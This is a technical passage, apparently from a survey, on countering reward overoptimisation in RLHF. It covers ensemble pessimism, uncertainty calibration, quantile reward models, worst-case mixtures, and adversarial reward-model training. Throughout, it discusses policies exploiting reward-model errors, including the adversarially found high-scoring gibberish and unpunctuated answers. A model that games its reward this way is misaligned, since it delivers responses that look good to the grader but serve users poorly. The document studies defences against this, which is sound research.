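The exact formula prefers A when $\beta$ is above about 2.6 and B when it is lower. The shortcut switches at about 2.2. At $\beta = 1$ it is too generous to A, because it ignores the skew that the single low score creates. At $\beta = 0.1$ it values A at −5.65, far below A's lowest score of −1.0. (The table divides the squared deviations by five, as UWO does; Hahami and colleagues divide by four, which would give −7.4.)

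Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models, two of which give a suspect response a low score. They point out that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores can justify a value below the minimum. The true reward might still be lower than all the scores, since five or ten scores are only a sample. But −5.65 would then depend entirely on assuming a normal distribution, which poorly describes four scores near 2 and one at −1.

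### How much pessimism to choose

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, written here as $\beta_\pi$, which removes the need to tune $\lambda$ separately. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two need not match, because $\beta_\pi$ limits how far the policy moves and $\beta$ limits how far the adversary moves. A developer with a weak reference policy and accurate reward models might want a low $\beta_\pi$ so that the policy can change a lot. Setting $\beta$ to the same low value would then make the reward extremely pessimistic, even though the reward models are accurate.

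The difference is large in practice. Coste and colleagues stopped overoptimisation with an ensemble and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Under the tied formula, that coefficient would give a variance weight of $\lambda = 50$ and a value of about −69 for response A. One of the weights they used for UWO was 0.1, which corresponds to an adversary with $\beta = 5$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ may compensate for variance estimates that are too large or too small. They also take UWO's success as a sign that the scores in real ensembles are fairly symmetric, with a single peak. That inference is weak, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ the skew term is only $\kappa_3/150$, so UWO could work well whatever the shape of the score distribution.

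With a single reward model, the ideal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Training on the mean score uses the geometric mean of these multipliers. If the two coefficients are equal, training on the entropic reward uses the harmonic mean of the multipliers. For A at $\beta = 1$, the geometric mean is 3.9 and the harmonic mean is 1.5.

The arithmetic mean of the same multipliers is 5.7, and a standard Bayesian argument leads to it. Hahami and colleagues treat "this response is optimal" as an event whose probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, average that probability over $p$, and apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The effective reward is then

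$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which is never below the mean. Uncertainty now makes a response more attractive, and A is worth 1.75. So uncertainty about the reward does not by itself justify caution. The caution comes from assuming an adversary, and the best reason for that assumption is empirical: optimisation tends to find the responses that a reward model overrates.

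### Estimating the spread from a few scores

Ensembles usually have between three and ten members, which is too few to estimate a distribution well. Putting their scores directly into the exact formula gives a value that is too high on average, because a small sample often misses the low rewards that matter most. This bias grows with $\sigma/\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, a single low score can also determine the result.

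The shortcut needs only a mean and a variance, but the variance is hard to estimate too. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

or about 71% for five members. The ten output layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained would still leave an error of 47%, and getting down to 10% takes about 200 members. At $\beta = 0.1$, a true variance of 1 calls for a penalty of 5 points, and an estimate from five members would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Best-of-n would make this worse, since it would favour responses whose variance happened to come out too low.

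Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give even less information about skew and the higher terms. This is reasonable when $\beta$ is large and the penalty is small. But when $\beta$ is small, the exact formula at least cannot fall below the lowest score.

### Whether the spread reflects the error

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches the size of the actual errors. The entropic formula depends on calibration because it takes $p$ as given. If five reward models make the same mistake and agree closely, $\sigma^2$ is near zero and every value of $\beta$ gives nearly the same inflated reward.

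Errors can also be mostly in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Before recalibration, these models consistently overestimated that chance, especially when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems came from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A distribution centred on such an estimate is centred too high, and a penalty for its spread corrects the bias only by chance. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero.

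A developer could avoid ensembles by training one network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preference pairs alone cannot determine the scale of these numbers, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This rescaling does change the effective reward, because the penalty depends on the square of the standard deviation.

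For example, suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian formula gives them values of 1.5 and about 1.0. Multiplying all four numbers by 4 does not change how well the network fits the data, but the values become 0 and 3.9, which reverses their order.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores corresponding to the two probabilities, then

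$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

They tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. In best-of-n, choosing responses by a low quantile of their estimated reward led to a higher average gold reward than choosing by a higher quantile. Under PPO, policies trained against the two-label reward models stayed stable, while the gold reward soon fell for policies trained against the ordinary mean-and-variance model. The variance may not explain all of the improvement, because the extra labels, which came from an external reward model or a language model acting as judge, also improved the ranking of responses. In one comparison, accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs, rose from 73.2% to 82.1%.

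### Comparing sources of uncertainty

The four methods that *RewardUQ* compares are:

- Head ensemble: twenty small networks score the output of one frozen language model.
- LoRA ensemble: eight low-rank adapters, each with its own output layer, modify a shared language model.
- Dropout: a language model trained directly on preference pairs scores each response twenty times, with a random part of its final representation switched off each time.
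- Bayesian linear head: a single output layer has a normal distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Its uncertainty about a response is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the network's representation of the response and $H$ summarises the differences between preferred and rejected responses in training. The uncertainty is large in directions that the training data hardly covered.

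The researchers built these on Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork models from the same family, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of cost, they used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench.

Each method gives an interval around every score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect predictions, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the ranking score is

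$$\frac{T_c}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{F_c}{F + 0.2T}.$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 50 of them confidently, and is confident about 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.48. Making all 20 mistakes confidently would lower the score to 0.04.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting network mattered most for these two methods because they keep it frozen. Starting from an ordinary Qwen3 model, they scored lower than the LoRA and dropout methods, which adjust the network. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

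Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, and the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was usually below 0.10. The check on the intervals is weaker, because it penalises an interval only when the observed rate falls outside it, so very wide intervals would pass. The researchers also set the interval width by multiplying the uncertainty by a fixed factor, which was 2 for the head ensemble and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The entropic formula needs the actual size of $\sigma$, since doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the Gaussian penalty, and a high ranking score does not guarantee that the size is right.

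### When rewards are not normally distributed

A response that some people love and others hate has a reward distribution with two peaks, which a mean and a variance describe badly. Quantile regression instead estimates points along the distribution, such as the 5% quantile, which is the value that the reward falls below 5% of the time. The training loss for this quantile is 0.95 for each point by which the model overestimates a training score and 0.05 for each point by which it underestimates one, which pushes its estimate towards the low end.

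Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimated 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. Linear layers on a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model produced the estimates, and another network weighted the attributes according to the prompt. The combined model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute.

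Dorka trained a cautious policy with the reward $-\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda r}]$, averaged over the quantiles. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, this reward ranks responses in the same order as the entropic formula because both use the same expectation. Omitting the logarithm changes the spacing between rewards, however, so the trained policy could still differ. Compared with a policy trained on the expected reward, the cautious policy had higher reward quantiles from 5% to 25% and a similar mean. Dorka scored both policies with the same quantile model that supplied the training reward, so the experiment cannot detect overoptimisation.

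Dorka's distribution also describes the variation in people's ratings, which more data would not remove, rather than the reward model's own error. A reward model could predict a narrow range of ratings for an unfamiliar response and be completely wrong. The method also averages the attributes' quantiles, which hides some disagreement between attributes. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another is certain to score 1, equal weights put every combined quantile at 0.5, with no spread.

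Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, added a calibration step to quantile regression. They held back 20% of the training data and chose intervals wide enough to contain at least 90% of the held-back ratings. They ranked test responses by interval width and measured prediction accuracy on the half with the narrowest intervals. On the HelpSteer dataset, their model explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for an ordinary ensemble.

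The proposed use in GRPO reduces an uncertain response's influence on training instead of lowering its reward. In one example, a padded answer scores 20 and a good, brief one scores 8, in a group with a mean of 9. A wide interval would nearly eliminate the padded answer's influence. But the method still compares each response with the unweighted group mean, which includes the inflated 20, so training would still discourage the good answer.

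The main experiments test predictions on existing data, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of trained policies to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable once the policy's responses differ greatly from the calibration data.

Quantiles also help when low rewards are so extreme that $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ is infinite. For that case, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the CVaR of $p$, which averages the lowest part of one response's reward distribution rather than a policy's worst responses. A developer could average the lowest few of Dorka's 19 quantiles, but a disaster with a probability of 2% would lie below all of them.

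## Mixing the nominal and the worst-case objective

Training only on the lowest score discards the developer's best estimate of the reward. Yan and colleagues (2024) keep both in a method that they call reward-robust RLHF, which maximises a weighted sum:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

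Here $\hat r$ is the nominal reward, the single best estimate, and $\mathcal R$ is the uncertainty set, the collection of reward functions that might be correct. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary RLHF, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the worst case counts. (In UWO a larger $\lambda$ means more caution; here it means less.)

The nominal term does not depend on which $r$ turns out to be the worst, so it can move inside the minimum:

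$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\lambda\,\hat r(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,r(x,y)\big].$$

The mixture is therefore still a worst-case objective, but over a smaller uncertainty set, obtained by moving every reward function in the original set a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the nominal one.

### Four reasons for the compromise

The weighted sum comes from Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choices in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. Xu and Mannor gave four reasons for not optimising the worst case alone, and Yan and colleagues repeat them almost word for word:

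- The resulting policy may be too conservative, with mediocre performance under every possible reward function.
- Its quality depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set, which is often ad hoc.
- The nominal reward may be close to the true one, in which case nominal performance helps to predict true performance.
- Insisting on the best worst case can sharply reduce nominal performance, while relaxing both goals a little may give a good balance.

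Xu and Mannor illustrate the last point with a machine that costs more to run as it wears out. The operator can replace it at a known price, but the running costs are uncertain. Going from the purely nominal policy to the purely worst-case one raises the nominal cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and lowers the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7. When they simulated each policy 300 times with randomly drawn costs, policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average cost but did worse on a measure that heavily penalised large costs.

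In their problem, the operator can see the whole trade-off before choosing $\lambda$, because the best policy changes at only a finite number of values of $\lambda$ and a variant of linear programming finds these values in turn. Text generation resembles the case they can solve, since the next state is the text so far plus one token and only the reward is uncertain. But a language model's policy is far too large for linear programming, so each value of $\lambda$ needs its own training run. Yan and colleagues tried six values.

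Two of the four reasons are weaker for language models. The second is weaker because the mixture reduces the dependence on the uncertainty set but does not remove it when $\lambda$ is below 1. The third holds only if a nominal reward that is close to the truth on familiar responses stays close on the unusual ones that optimisation favours.

### Two different minima

The written objective uses the reward function that is least favourable to the policy as a whole, whereas WCO takes the lowest score for each response. The two can recommend different policies even when there are only two responses to choose from:

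| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the response-level minimum, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so the best policy always gives B. Under the policy-level minimum, always giving B is also worth 1, because model 1 gives it the lower score. Giving A a quarter of the time raises this to 1.5, the average score under both models. Hedging between responses that different models score highly can therefore raise the policy-level minimum, but not the response-level minimum.

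Xu and Mannor start from the policy-level minimum but assume that the uncertainty in one state is independent of the uncertainty in any other. The minimum then splits into a separate problem for each state. If a prompt is a state and a whole response is an action, their version lies between the other two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\min_i r_i\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i]\big] \;\le\; \min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i\big].$$

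Independence also makes the worst case easier to optimise. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general when both rewards and transitions are uncertain, but that independence between states allows a step-by-step solution. This difficulty need not arise with five reward models and known transitions, because a developer could average each model's scores over a batch of responses and train on whichever model gave the lowest average.

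Yan and colleagues' experiments appear to use the response-level minimum instead. They plot the distribution of the minimum scores, which is narrower than the distribution from a single output head and contains more underestimates. A policy-level minimum would just reproduce the scores of one head. The reward in training is then

$$R_\lambda(x,y) = \lambda\,\hat r(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\min_i r_i(x,y),$$

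which is a blend of WCO and the nominal reward, and is more pessimistic than the objective they wrote down.

In the earlier example, response A scored 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and −1.0, and response B scored 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0. If the first model is the nominal one, $R_\lambda$ is $3\lambda - 1$ for A and $0.9 + 0.1\lambda$ for B, so A ranks first only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.66. If the fifth model is the nominal one, $R_\lambda$ for A is −1.0 for every $\lambda$. The choice of nominal reward can therefore matter as much as the weight.

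### A reward model with five heads

To save computation, Yan and colleagues put five output heads on one shared network. Each head gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every response. They call this a Bayesian reward model ensemble.

Training has two stages. The first produces an ordinary reward model with one head, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, the five heads learn to match targets calculated from the first model's predictions. If that model gives a probability $p$ that response $y^w$ beats $y^l$, the targets are

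$$t^w = \alpha\big(p - \tfrac12\big), \qquad t^l = \alpha\big(\tfrac12 - p\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. At $p = 0.9$ the targets are $0.4\alpha$ and $-0.4\alpha$. The targets give all five heads the same zero and a similar range, which a minimum needs. Each training pair goes to one head at random, so each head learns from a different fifth of the data.

In training, a head's score is $\mu_i + a\sigma_i$, where $a$ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the squared distance between the score and the target. When the policy is trained later, the nominal reward for a response is the mean $\mu_i$ of the head with the smallest $\sigma_i$ for that response. This head can differ between responses, so the nominal reward need not be any single head's reward function.

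Yan and colleagues argue that a small $\sigma_i$ indicates confidence, because the loss pushes it down as training proceeds. Averaging the squared error over $a$ shows a problem with this:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[(\mu_i + a\sigma_i - t)^2\big] = (\mu_i - t)^2 + \sigma_i^2.$$

The two terms are separate, so the loss is lowest at $\sigma_i = 0$ however far $\mu_i$ is from the target. A normal likelihood would penalise a standard deviation that was too small for the error. The values of $\sigma_i$ left after training may still carry some information, since training will have reduced them more for familiar kinds of response. But the loss does not fit $\sigma_i$ to the size of the head's error, so the head with the smallest $\sigma_i$ may simply be the one whose $\sigma_i$ was reduced most in training.

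The targets also limit what the five heads can disagree about. Both targets come from the first model's probability, so swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" leaves the second-stage loss unchanged. Human judgements therefore affect this stage only through the first model, and all five heads learn any mistakes in its predictions. Their disagreement measures how differently they imitate that model, so it is a poor guide to that model's errors.

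On held-out preference pairs, the nominal score picked the preferred response 75.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary reward model. This small gain is weak evidence that the heads disagree where they should. Sharing a network may not be a serious handicap, though. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy reached similar gold rewards whether the ensemble was three linear heads on one network or three full reward models.

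Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop the policy from exploiting an error that all the heads share. They suggest combining reward models built on different language models, and examined five with 8 to 177 billion parameters, whose average scores ranged from −1.0 to 6.7 and accuracies from 78.9% to 95.0%. They propose rescaling each model's scores by its own mean and standard deviation. This would correct overall differences in scale but not offsets that vary by prompt, and taking the minimum would still let a low score from the least accurate model override a high score from the most accurate one. Because of the cost, they did not train a policy this way.

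### What happened over 800 steps

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned language model from Meta, at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and tested it after 200 and 800 steps. They trained the reward model on two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The 16 benchmarks covered school mathematics, science questions, common sense, reading and other abilities.

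They report average accuracy gains over standard training ($\lambda = 1$) for two settings, 0.4 and 0.6. Their benchmark scores reproduce these figures, to within rounding, if each change is divided by the starting model's accuracy and the results are averaged over the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| $\lambda$ | Gain over standard training, 200 steps | 800 steps |
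|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum only) | 0.39% | 2.23% |
| 0.2 | 0.65% | 2.22% |
| 0.4 | 0.99% | 2.42% |
| 0.6 | 1.40% | 2.03% |
| 0.8 | 0.80% | 1.30% |

These are relative gains. In percentage points of accuracy, the gain for 0.4 is about 0.6 at 200 steps and 1.1 at 800, and the gain for 0.6 is about 0.8 at 200 steps and 0.9 at 800.

At 200 steps the mixtures did better than the minimum alone. By 800 steps the minimum alone did better than one of the two recommended settings and worse than the other. The experiment therefore supports giving the minimum a substantial weight, but gives little support to the four reasons for avoiding the pure worst case. Longer training might separate the settings again.

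GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accounts for about 40% of the average gain at $\lambda = 0.4$ and nearly half at $\lambda = 0.6$. Without it, the gains fall to about 1.6% and 1.1%. Standard training lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 33.2% to 31.5%, while the two mixtures raised it to 36.2% and 36.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the final scores are 63.5% for both mixtures and 63.6% for standard training, although Yan and colleagues say that the mixture reduced the harm done by standard training.

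Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K accuracy near 34% on about 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and most of the other gains are smaller than that. The figures may also be unreliable. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding scored out of 100, the same starting model scores 61.7 in the 200-step results and 64.9 in the 800-step results, a gap as large as any between the $\lambda$ settings.

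Yan and colleagues give one set of scores for each $\lambda$, with no spread over repeated runs. The four settings from 0 to 0.6 had similar gains at 800 steps, so a single lucky run with the minimum is unlikely to explain the gains. But every gain in a column is measured against the same standard run. If that run happened to go badly, particularly on GSM8K, all five settings would look better than they are.

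The "long-term stability" that Yan and colleagues claim refers to ability over the course of training. Their results are only indirect evidence about decline within a run, because the benchmarks do not measure the helpfulness that the reward model was meant to predict. Average accuracy under standard training did not decline. It was 0.01% above the starting model's at 200 steps and 0.19% above it at 800. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and a policy could improve on all of them while its sampled answers to the same question varied more in quality.

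### Minimum, maximum and random rewards

A second experiment, run for 1,000 steps, compared optimising the minimum of the five scores with optimising the maximum. The minimum did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and the maximum on three, with a tie on arithmetic. On some benchmarks, such as ARC (science questions) and PIQA (physical common sense), results with the minimum improved more slowly at first but kept improving, while results with the maximum gradually got worse.

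Yan and colleagues conclude that over-scoring does more harm than under-scoring. As evidence, they compared the scores with the ratings in UltraFeedback, which they treated as the truth. A single head's score was too high about as often as it was too low, while the minimum of the five heads was usually too low. However, the harm depends on which responses the errors favour, and a bias that is the same for every response does none. The maximum gives a response a high reward if any one head overrates it, whereas the minimum does so only if all five do.

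Few developers would train on the maximum, so the mean is a more useful comparison. The mean's results fell between those of the minimum and the maximum and also tended to decline after 800 steps. A mixture with $\lambda = 0.6$ beat the mean on most of the datasets where PPO had much effect. Eisenstein and colleagues had found the opposite order for best-of-n, where the mean beat the minimum. The difference may arise because PPO lets a policy move further towards responses that one head scores too highly, but the heads in the two studies also differ greatly.

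In the last test, each head's score was a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for 200 steps. A control run gave every response a reward of zero. Nearly all benchmark scores fell. The drop was smallest with the zero reward, larger with the minimum of the random rewards and largest with a random reward.

Yan and colleagues' explanation is that a constant reward gives PPO nothing to learn from, because once PPO predicts the reward correctly, no response scores better than predicted. The minimum of several random scores varies less than a single score, so it is closer to a constant and does less damage.

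By that reasoning, averaging would protect the policy even better, because the mean of five independent scores varies less than their minimum (a standard deviation of 0.45, against 0.67). Multiplying a single random score by 0.45 would have the same effect without any ensemble. The test shows only that weaker noise does less harm, not that the minimum can distinguish good responses from bad ones.

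### How much comes from slower learning

The same explanation could apply to the main experiment. If the minimum narrows the range of rewards, it may delay damage just by making the policy learn more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a reward model's scores vary little over the policy's responses, the training objective is nearly flat, however accurate the model is. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

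Narrowing the range also strengthens the KL penalty. If all rewards shrink by a factor $c$, the objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

With $c = 0.67$, the penalty is effectively 1.5 times as strong. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raising the learning rate speeds up training but cannot undo this change. Its simulations varied the reward's scale relative to the KL penalty by factors from 1/16 to 64. When the reward counted for more, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. Training levelled off without a fall when the reward counted for less, but at a much lower reward. A smaller reward scale can therefore produce a stable curve without making the reward more accurate.

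If the minimum worked only by strengthening the KL penalty, it would not necessarily produce a better policy. It would act much like early stopping, as the penalty did for Gao and colleagues, and would not raise the peak. However, they noticed that PPO's limit on step size, which also slows the policy, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. So slower learning might have some benefit beyond early stopping.

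Parts of Yan and colleagues' data fit this account. Training with the minimum alone had progressed less than training with the mixtures at 200 steps, but had caught up by 800. Coste and colleagues also found a clearer advantage for ensembles when they extended PPO from 3,000 to 6,000 steps with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models. Slower learning or better rewards could explain that result, because either would matter more once a single reward model had begun to mislead the policy.

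Other results suggest that slower learning is not the whole explanation. If the heads' errors are symmetric, the minimum and the maximum of five scores have equally narrow ranges, yet the minimum did better than the maximum. If the errors are independent, the mean has an even narrower range, but it also did worse than the minimum.

The benchmark scores support the same conclusion. At 200 steps the standard run had changed least, although slower learning should keep a policy closer to its starting point. Five of the standard run's 16 scores were identical to the starting model's. Across the 15 accuracy benchmarks, the average absolute change was about 0.2% for standard training and 0.7% for the minimum alone. At 800 steps the figures were 1.1% and 2.5%. Benchmark accuracy is only a rough measure of how far a policy has moved, since a policy's style can change completely while its multiple-choice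 answers stay the same.

These experiments cannot show how much of the benefit comes from slower learning and how much from better rewards. Separating the two would require training on the nominal reward alone, scaled down until its scores varied as little as the minimum's, and comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Yan and colleagues' only control for reward size was the zero reward in the random test. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer who sees a steadier curve with the minimum should first check whether a smaller reward scale or a stronger KL penalty would give the same result with only one reward model.

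## Training the reward model itself for the worst case

A developer can also train the reward model itself for the worst case before any policy training begins, instead of combining the scores of several finished models. Three recent methods do this by training the reward model against an adversary. In one, the adversary picks among sampled responses; in another, it writes its own; in the third, it changes the weight of each comparison in the preference data. Each method produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

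### Scoring down what best-of-n selects

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n would select with it. They call the method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average score that reward model $r$ gives to the responses of policy $\pi$. The objective is then

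$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The set $\Pi_n$ contains every policy that draws $n$ responses from a fixed model and returns the one that some reward model ranks highest. Without the reference policy's score in the formula, the reward model could satisfy the objective by lowering all its scores equally.

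The inner maximum has an exact answer. Under a given reward model, no way of choosing among $n$ samples earns a higher score than taking that model's own favourite. PET therefore never has to train a policy, and each step is simple:

1. For each prompt in a batch, sample $n$ responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Sample one response from the reference policy.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, and add $\gamma$ times the Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of preference pairs.
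4. Adjust the reward model to reduce this total.

A case with two responses shows how cautious the result is. Suppose the reference policy always gives response B, best-of-n can also find response A, and the data contain many comparisons of the two, in which a fraction $p$ of people prefer A. If A leads by $\Delta > 0$ points, the total is

$$\Delta - \gamma\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

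which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p - 1/\gamma$. Xu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$, so a response that 80% of people prefer gets a lead that implies only 70%. If between 50% and 60% prefer A, the two scores end up tied. And if the data never compare A with B, nothing holds A's score up, and it falls until best-of-n has no reason to choose it.

PET should therefore lose accuracy on ordinary pairs where the preference is close. Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's loss on the preference data was as low as the original's, but they do not report its accuracy on held-out pairs.

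They prove that, with enough comparisons, the selected responses are nearly as good as those of any best-of-n policy that the data cover well. Their bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but its constant is so large that, with scores between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is above 17 points, although no two policies can differ by more than 10. The proof also assumes that the final reward model is the least favourable one for the final policy. The minimax objective ensures this only if training reaches a point where neither the policy nor the reward model can improve against the other, and neural networks may not reach one.

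### What happens without a KL penalty

The main experiments used 1-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate was 39.2% using the PET reward model and 32.0% using the ordinary one. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at $n = 128$, the largest value tested, so overoptimisation had not yet begun. PET's advantage therefore seems to come from ranking typical samples better rather than from preventing a later decline.

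PPO gave a harder test:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the PET reward produced the best policy in the table. That policy had moved far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. Combining the PET reward with the KL penalty lowered the score by almost five points.

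The two best win rates against human summaries were 40.8% and 40.2%, so PET made the KL penalty unnecessary but hardly raised the win rate. When the judge compared the two policies' summaries directly, the PET policy won 57.2% of the time. Against a policy trained directly on the preference pairs, the PET policy won about half the time.

It is also unclear why PET worked so far from the reference policy. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples, while the PET policy reached 114, so fine-tuning had lowered scores only for responses much closer to the starting point than those PPO later found. The theorem also covers only best-of-n policies. The lower scores may have carried over to more distant responses, but one successful setting is weak evidence that they usually do. Xu and colleagues compared policies after a single pass through the data, so the policy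 might still get worse with longer training.

PET's run-to-run variation over two random seeds differed between tasks. On summaries, its win rate averaged 41.4%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, its score averaged 96.1, with a standard error of 2.2, the widest spread of the five methods compared. The first seed alone had scored 98.3. Direct training on preference pairs scored 95.0 with almost no spread. Two runs are too few to measure variance well, but these results don't suggest that PET reduces it.

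### Searching for bad responses with high scores

PET's adversary can only pick from responses the base model already writes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate language model to write responses that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning rewards this adversary when the target reward model scores a response higher than usual for the prompt and a second reward model scores it very low. The adversary can write any response but cannot change the prompt.

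The team then adds about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, pairing each one, labelled as rejected, with an ordinary response that scored well. They train a new reward model from scratch on the expanded data. After two rounds, the search finds few such responses.

The method assigns the new labels without human checks, on the assumption that a response is bad if one reward model scores it highly and another scores it much lower. This assumption is mostly right for the responses that the search produces. The researchers ran the search against three leading public reward models and asked four people to compare the results with ordinary responses. Depending on the reward model, the people judged the response from the search worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long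 text.

Disagreement between reward models is much less informative about ordinary responses than about adversarial ones. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward for the adversary's responses, but only −0.05 for samples from the starting policy. This helps explain why taking the minimum across reward models gave weak results in best-of-n. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as UWO does, adds little except noise while the policy still produces ordinary text, and becomes useful only once the text becomes unusual. Bukharin and colleagues therefore use disagreement to find training examples and leave it out of the policy's reward.

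They tested the effect on policy training with 8-billion-parameter models. In the gold-reward test, the new reward models raised the peak gold reward only slightly, and most of the benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. With ordinary training, the gold reward there peaked after about 50 steps. With human preference data and language models as judges, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also steadier than when the reward was the mean of an ensemble, or that mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

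These results concern decline during training, the second kind of instability listed earlier. A developer who could stop at exactly the right step would gain little from the method. Few can, because outside a laboratory there is no gold reward to show when quality has peaked. For other developers, a long stretch of steady quality makes the choice of stopping point less risky. The results measure the delay before decline in training steps, so they don't show how much of it comes from slower learning.

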